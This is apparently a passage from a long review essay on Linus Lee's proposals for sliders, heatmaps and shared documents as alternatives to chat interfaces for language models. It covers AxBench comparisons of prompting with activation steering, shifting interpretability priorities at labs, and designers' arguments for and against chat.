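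Later tests mostly support that last point, though they use a different set-up. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Several methods steer the model by adding a direction to its internal numbers while it writes, which is close to Lee's idea of pointing a model at a destination. Another model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Each set of tests used 500 concepts.

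| Method | How it adds the concept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.894 |
| LoRA | A cheap form of extra training on examples | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction trained to both detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The difference between average positions with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction from a learned dictionary | 0.165 |

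Difference in means, which is close to the method Lee used in 2023, beat the sparse autoencoder, the method behind Prism, at steering. It was also better at detecting concepts in a text, scoring 0.942 against 0.695 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So Lee's older approach looks like the better choice when a designer knows which quality she wants and has examples of it. The advantage of a sparse autoencoder is that it can find features nobody thought to look for. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose its features, its detection score rose to 0.917 but its steering didn't improve. Choosing features this way would therefore help heatmaps, which rely on detection, more than sliders, which rely on steering.

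Two other results from *AxBench* bear on Lee's proposal. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the sparse autoencoder's score barely changed. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following its instructions, so a slider built this way would have the same effect as a writer moved it further.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the sparse autoencoder's low score on poor automatic labels, and a later study supports them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using the tags that people attach to Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the strength for each feature. On several forums the sparse autoencoder then steered about as well as LoRA, though prompting still worked better. Because they selected so heavily, their result shows that some of the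 autoencoder's features steer well, but not that a typical feature does. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model.

Part of the remaining gap may come from steering every word with equal strength. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's internal numbers and found large changes at some words and almost none at others. They trained a steering method to imitate this pattern, and it compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench*. It has a single strength setting, which a slider could control. But training it requires successful prompts for each quality, so a developer would still have to write them, though users would no longer see them.

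*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares prompting and steering at three levels of detail. Prompting scored about 3.0 at every level, while steering matched or beat it at the coarsest level and fell well behind at the finer ones. These results favour using steering to control broad qualities, whereas Lee had hoped above all for precise edits.

None of these tests had writers use a slider. They measure whether a concept appears in a new answer, not how easily a writer can get the amount she wants or whether the rest of her essay stays intact, so they don't show that people would rather type instructions. They do suggest that a good slider needn't depend on a model's internals. A developer can have the slider send a prompt such as "make this slightly less formal," and current evidence suggests that would probably produce better text than moving an embedding.

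Lee had counted on progress in interpretability, and he built Prism largely on methods that Anthropic had published. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models into interpretable parts to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their behaviour harder to monitor from the outside. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. These changes make it less likely that safety research will produce a complete and reliable dictionary of handles as a by-product, though they don't imply that features are an illusion.

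One of Anthropic's newer tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), is almost Contra in reverse. It uses one model trained to describe a language model's internal numbers in ordinary language, and another trained to recover the numbers from the description. In principle, a user could edit the description and convert it back into numbers to steer the language model, but she would be typing again rather than controlling it directly and continuously.

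## How the ideas were received and what was built

The first responses to Lee's controls for text came from people who had watched him use them. After his August 2022 demonstration at Betaworks, Johannes Mutter wrote that it felt like "an evolution of writing" and wondered about a keyboard that worked on ideas instead of characters. In *Updates on 2022/8/18* (2022), Lee said he preferred "keyboard" to "input method", his own name for the problem. A keyboard is a high standard to match, because each key always does the same thing, which lets people type without looking. One move in a latent space, by contrast, can change several things about a sentence at once.

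An interview in Every brought the demos to a wider audience that December. The interviewer had noticed Lee because he kept posting them on Twitter, and picked out three. One lets the user drag a sentence to make it longer or shorter, another offers style variations for an image prompt, and the third makes a sentence more positive or more polite. The interviewer calls the research important, but the conversation is mainly about the tools Lee used in his own work. One of them, CoStructure, highlights the main sentences of an article, ranking each by how many other sentences resemble it. Lee preferred this to a summary because the reader stays in the original text. The tool resembles the heatmaps he proposed in 2024, but it is biased toward repeated points, so a surprising result that the article mentions only once will rank low.

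Matt Webb's essay of 31 May 2024, *Here comes the Muybridge camera moment but for text*, is about the future of interacting with text. Lee, who had taken the idea of a boundary object from Webb's earlier piece on files, welcomed the essay in *Revival* (2024). He said it captured much of what he had been working toward for three years, and offered his own design sketches as ways to build the interfaces Webb described. His response does not show that Webb got these ideas from him.

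The fullest assessment is *The Bitter Layout*, a conference talk by the designer Maximillian Piras (2025). Piras traces the whole argument about chat back to Lee's post of May 2022, which he says "still holds up today". He takes up the post's historical argument but not its stronger one about working memory. He also concedes that ChatGPT's success embarrassed the designers who had predicted something else, and recalls a jibe by Swyx, a writer on AI engineering, that such designers announce the end of chat, show an impressive demo and go back to using ChatGPT.

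These responses are friendly and informal, and nobody in them tries to find out whether Lee's controls help people write.

### Similar views

Many other people have complained about chat, so it is easy to overstate Lee's influence. *Language Model Sketchbook, or Why I Hate Chatbots*, by the designer Maggie Appleton, is a borderline case. Piras dates it to June 2023. Appleton calls the chatbot "the lazy solution" and refers readers to "a few of my friends" for the full argument, without naming them. She also grants that chat is flexible, familiar and easy to build.

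Lee's handles change how a finished thought sounds, while most of Appleton's tools are meant to make the writer reconsider it. A separate voice is useful for that, and her sketch Daemons provides one without a chat window. In it, several characters watch a writer at work. One plays devil's advocate, another fetches evidence, and a suggestion fades if the writer ignores it. Another sketch, Branches, lays out chains of causes and consequences. A third, Epi, puts requests such as finding evidence or pointing out assumptions in a right-click menu.

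Amelia Wattenberger's *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* appeared a month before Appleton's sketchbook, and the programmer Simon Willison called it convincing. It argues that a good tool makes clear how people should use it, which an empty text box doesn't. Conffab's *Post-Chat UI* (2025) quotes Wattenberger and recommends keeping chat as a fallback for most products. Haskell for all's *Chat is the least interesting interface to LLMs* (2026) doesn't mention Lee. It argues that people would rather press buttons and move sliders than write long requests, and would rather look at a table or graph than read long answers. Language models can already produce such controls, so the post urges developers to move users away from prose as quickly as possible.

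That last argument is plausible for choosing a date or a price range, but it doesn't show that writers want sliders. Someone choosing a date already knows the exact value, whereas "less formal" has no exact value. A writer may only be able to express what she wants in a sentence, such as "make this sound less like a lawyer, but keep the apology."

### The case for chat

The technology writer Jasmine Sun makes the best case for chat as a design in *Talk Is Cheap* (2025). Sun accepts Lee's description of conversation as a thin wrapper around text completion, but argues that the wrapper was what mattered. OpenAI had offered programmers access to GPT-3 a full year before ChatGPT, and the public barely noticed. People already chat with friends, colleagues and customer support, so they knew how to use a chat interface. ChatGPT was also free and ran on a better model, so the comparison isn't clean,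 but it still counts against the view that chat is a placeholder.

Sun also points out that interfaces can exclude people. She cites a Chinese woman who can't read or write but uses WeChat constantly through voice messages, photos and videos. A formality slider or a shared document would be no use to her. But Sun also worries that chat's familiarity leads people to trust a chatbot as they would a person, and she would like users to be more alert to this.

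A later defence of chat interfaces rests on what agents can do. In April 2026, people were arguing about a social media post which observed that three business software companies, Linear, PostHog and Attio, had all put a chat bar on their home pages. Critics said that a blank box hides what a product can do. In *The Chat Bar Isn't Lazy Design*, Polat (2026) replies that this criticism applies to software used as a set of tools, whereas software with an agent in it is more like a coworker. You don't need a dashboard to work with a coworker, because you can send a message, answer a question or two and wait for the result. Polat expects direct manipulation to survive but become secondary.

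But besides exchanging messages, coworkers send back drafts, mark up spreadsheets and point at things on a screen. Polat's comparison is therefore a good argument for assigning work by chat, but a poor one for using chat to inspect the results. He also offers a commercial explanation for the three home pages. He says software companies fear becoming mere plugins to Claude or ChatGPT, so they are trying to get users to start their work in the companies' own products. If he is right, the spread of chat bars is better evidence of the companies' worries than of what users find easiest.

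Lee had granted much of this in a talk he gave while at Notion, *Generative Interfaces Beyond Chat*, published by the MLOps Community. He called chat "super useful" and asked how designers could build on it. He said chat products start with almost no context, so the user has to put everything into the prompt. In Microsoft's Copilot for Excel, for example, a user who wanted help with a column of sales figures had to describe it in the sidebar, although it was already on the screen. By contrast, someone building with a partner can say "the blue brick" because the partner can see the bricks.

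Lee's solution was to let people select something before asking about it. A user would click the column, and the program would suggest the most likely actions, such as filtering or totalling. She could also drag a paragraph into the middle of a typed request. If none of the suggestions fitted, she could use chat as an "escape hatch". This deals with the blank box while keeping the flexibility that Sun and Polat value. It depends on good predictions, and Lee acknowledged that earlier predictive interfaces had put designers off because their models could predict only simple actions.

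### Why chat products kept their shape

Piras has another explanation for why chat lasted, based more on how easily new models can be added than on whether people like it. He argues that as long as each new model is noticeably better than the last, an interface's main job is to make the next one available. A company with a chat product can add the new model to a menu, and the whole product improves. A company with an interface carefully designed for one task may have to redesign it. He expects specialised designs to get their chance once models are better than a given task requires.

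Of Lee's two proposals, the shared document passes Piras's test easily, because a better model can edit the same page. A slider passes if it sends a hidden prompt, but not if it moves an embedding, because the direction for "more formal" is specific to one model's latent space. With each new model, the developer has to find the directions again, label them and check that they work. The new features may also not match the old ones. Lee found narrower features in larger models, so a writer used to one control might have to learn several replacements.

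In an undated note on Linus's stream, Lee calls interface an "under-invested common good" and says that interface innovation is hard to defend in the market. A competitor can copy a good control as soon as it appears, while a better model is much harder to copy.

### Documents, tables and generated apps

The shared document has become an ordinary feature of chat products. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Artifacts, which keeps a document or a small working program next to the conversation as it continues. OpenAI followed in October 2024 with Canvas, a document editor beside ChatGPT. A user can highlight a paragraph in Canvas and ask for a shorter version, and only that paragraph changes, whereas Lee's Contra rewrote the whole passage every time.

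Canvas also launched with sliders for length and reading level, so a version of Lee's handle on an essay appeared in a mass-market product within two and a half years. The sliders control only a couple of qualities, chosen by OpenAI, and the user waits for a rewrite instead of seeing the text change as she moves them. ChatGPT's popularity isn't evidence that people like these controls, because most of its users may never open them.

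A table can support a decision better than a page of prose. *Two LLM UI Patterns That Aren't Chat* describes a prototype that begins with search results, such as products or job candidates, and picks a few useful columns for them. Each question the user types becomes a new column, and the model answers it separately for every row. Lee's traveller could list five flights home, ask which of them leave her two full days in the city, and keep the answers next to the prices while she thinks about something else. The table is very close to the shared object Lee wanted, though the user still changes it by typing questions. Errors can be hard to spot, because a question asked of twenty rows produces twenty separate answers and a wrong one looks exactly like the rest.

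In December 2025 Google launched an early version of the made-to-order interfaces Lee had imagined in 2022. Its Disco browser builds simple apps from a user's open tabs, for filtering and combining information from different sites. That helps with research, one of the tasks Lee thought chat handled badly. The forum post *re imagining ai interfaces* had predicted interfaces that redesign themselves for 2027 or later.

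Evans (2025) raises the main doubt about such apps in *14 December 2025*. Designers of ordinary software use years of experience to decide which options people should see, and it isn't clear what happens when a model makes those decisions by itself. Regular users of a program also remember where its buttons are, and they lose that advantage if the program arranges them differently each time. Lee's talk had suggested a more modest design, in which a chatbot answers a question about the weather with a small widget that includes a slider for the time of day. The user can explore the forecast without writing another prompt, and loses very little if the widget is poor.

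### Working on the model's insides

Most users of controls built on a model's own features are still programmers, artists and researchers. In December 2024 Goodfire, an interpretability company, released Ember, a service that let developers search for features in a Llama model and turn them up or down. In 2025 it showed a tool that let people paint concepts onto a canvas and had an image model fill in the picture. Such a tool is easier to use with pictures than with prose. Lee recognised this difference in his talk, where he recommended offering users four images to choose from but admitted that four essays would be hard to use.

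Latent space has also become a subject for artists. According to Boing Boing's *The billion-dimensional map hidden inside every AI model* (2026), the writer Kevin Kelly considers it a creative medium as important as film, where every quality is a direction to travel in. (Models have billions of parameters, but their latent spaces usually have only thousands of dimensions.) Madi's *Latent Space Games* (2025) describes several browser pieces, including one in which the player's first word becomes the centre of the screen and each later word lands nearer or farther according to its similarity to the first. The piece reduces hundreds of dimensions to one relationship at a time. In *Morphological Murmurations* (2026), a depth camera tracks visitors' whole bodies as they move through a three-dimensional version of the embedding space of BERT, an older Google model, and a flock of simulated birds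 sets off spoken words in response to their movements. Lee's May 2022 essay had asked for "visual and sensory tricks" like these, though he wanted them for writing and thinking.

The academic work closest to Lee's appears to have developed independently. Gabrielle Benabdallah's *Interpretative Interfaces* (2026) proposes that readers without technical training should be able to handle a model's internal representations directly. None of the paper's 27 references is to Lee. It draws instead on literary theory and the history of the book, and its underlying view of interpretation comes from Benabdallah's doctoral dissertation, *Hermeneutic Engineering* (2025).

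In the proposed interface, a reader picks a token and follows it through the model. Software records the token's embedding at each of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and reduces these to a path on a flat map. The reader can compare the paths of several tokens and write notes on them, as medieval readers did in the margins of manuscripts. A flat map inevitably distorts distances between points in a space with more dimensions, so Benabdallah offers a "swatchbook" of different displays, arguing that no single picture of the layers is correct.

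Lee wants this access to give writers controls that do what they expect, so for him an odd result is a fault. Benabdallah thinks interpretation starts with odd results, because they give readers a reason to question the model. An interface for that purpose can succeed without steering the text accurately, which Lee has found the hardest part. The project is still at the prototype stage, and Benabdallah plans to try it out in workshops with scientists, teachers and artists.
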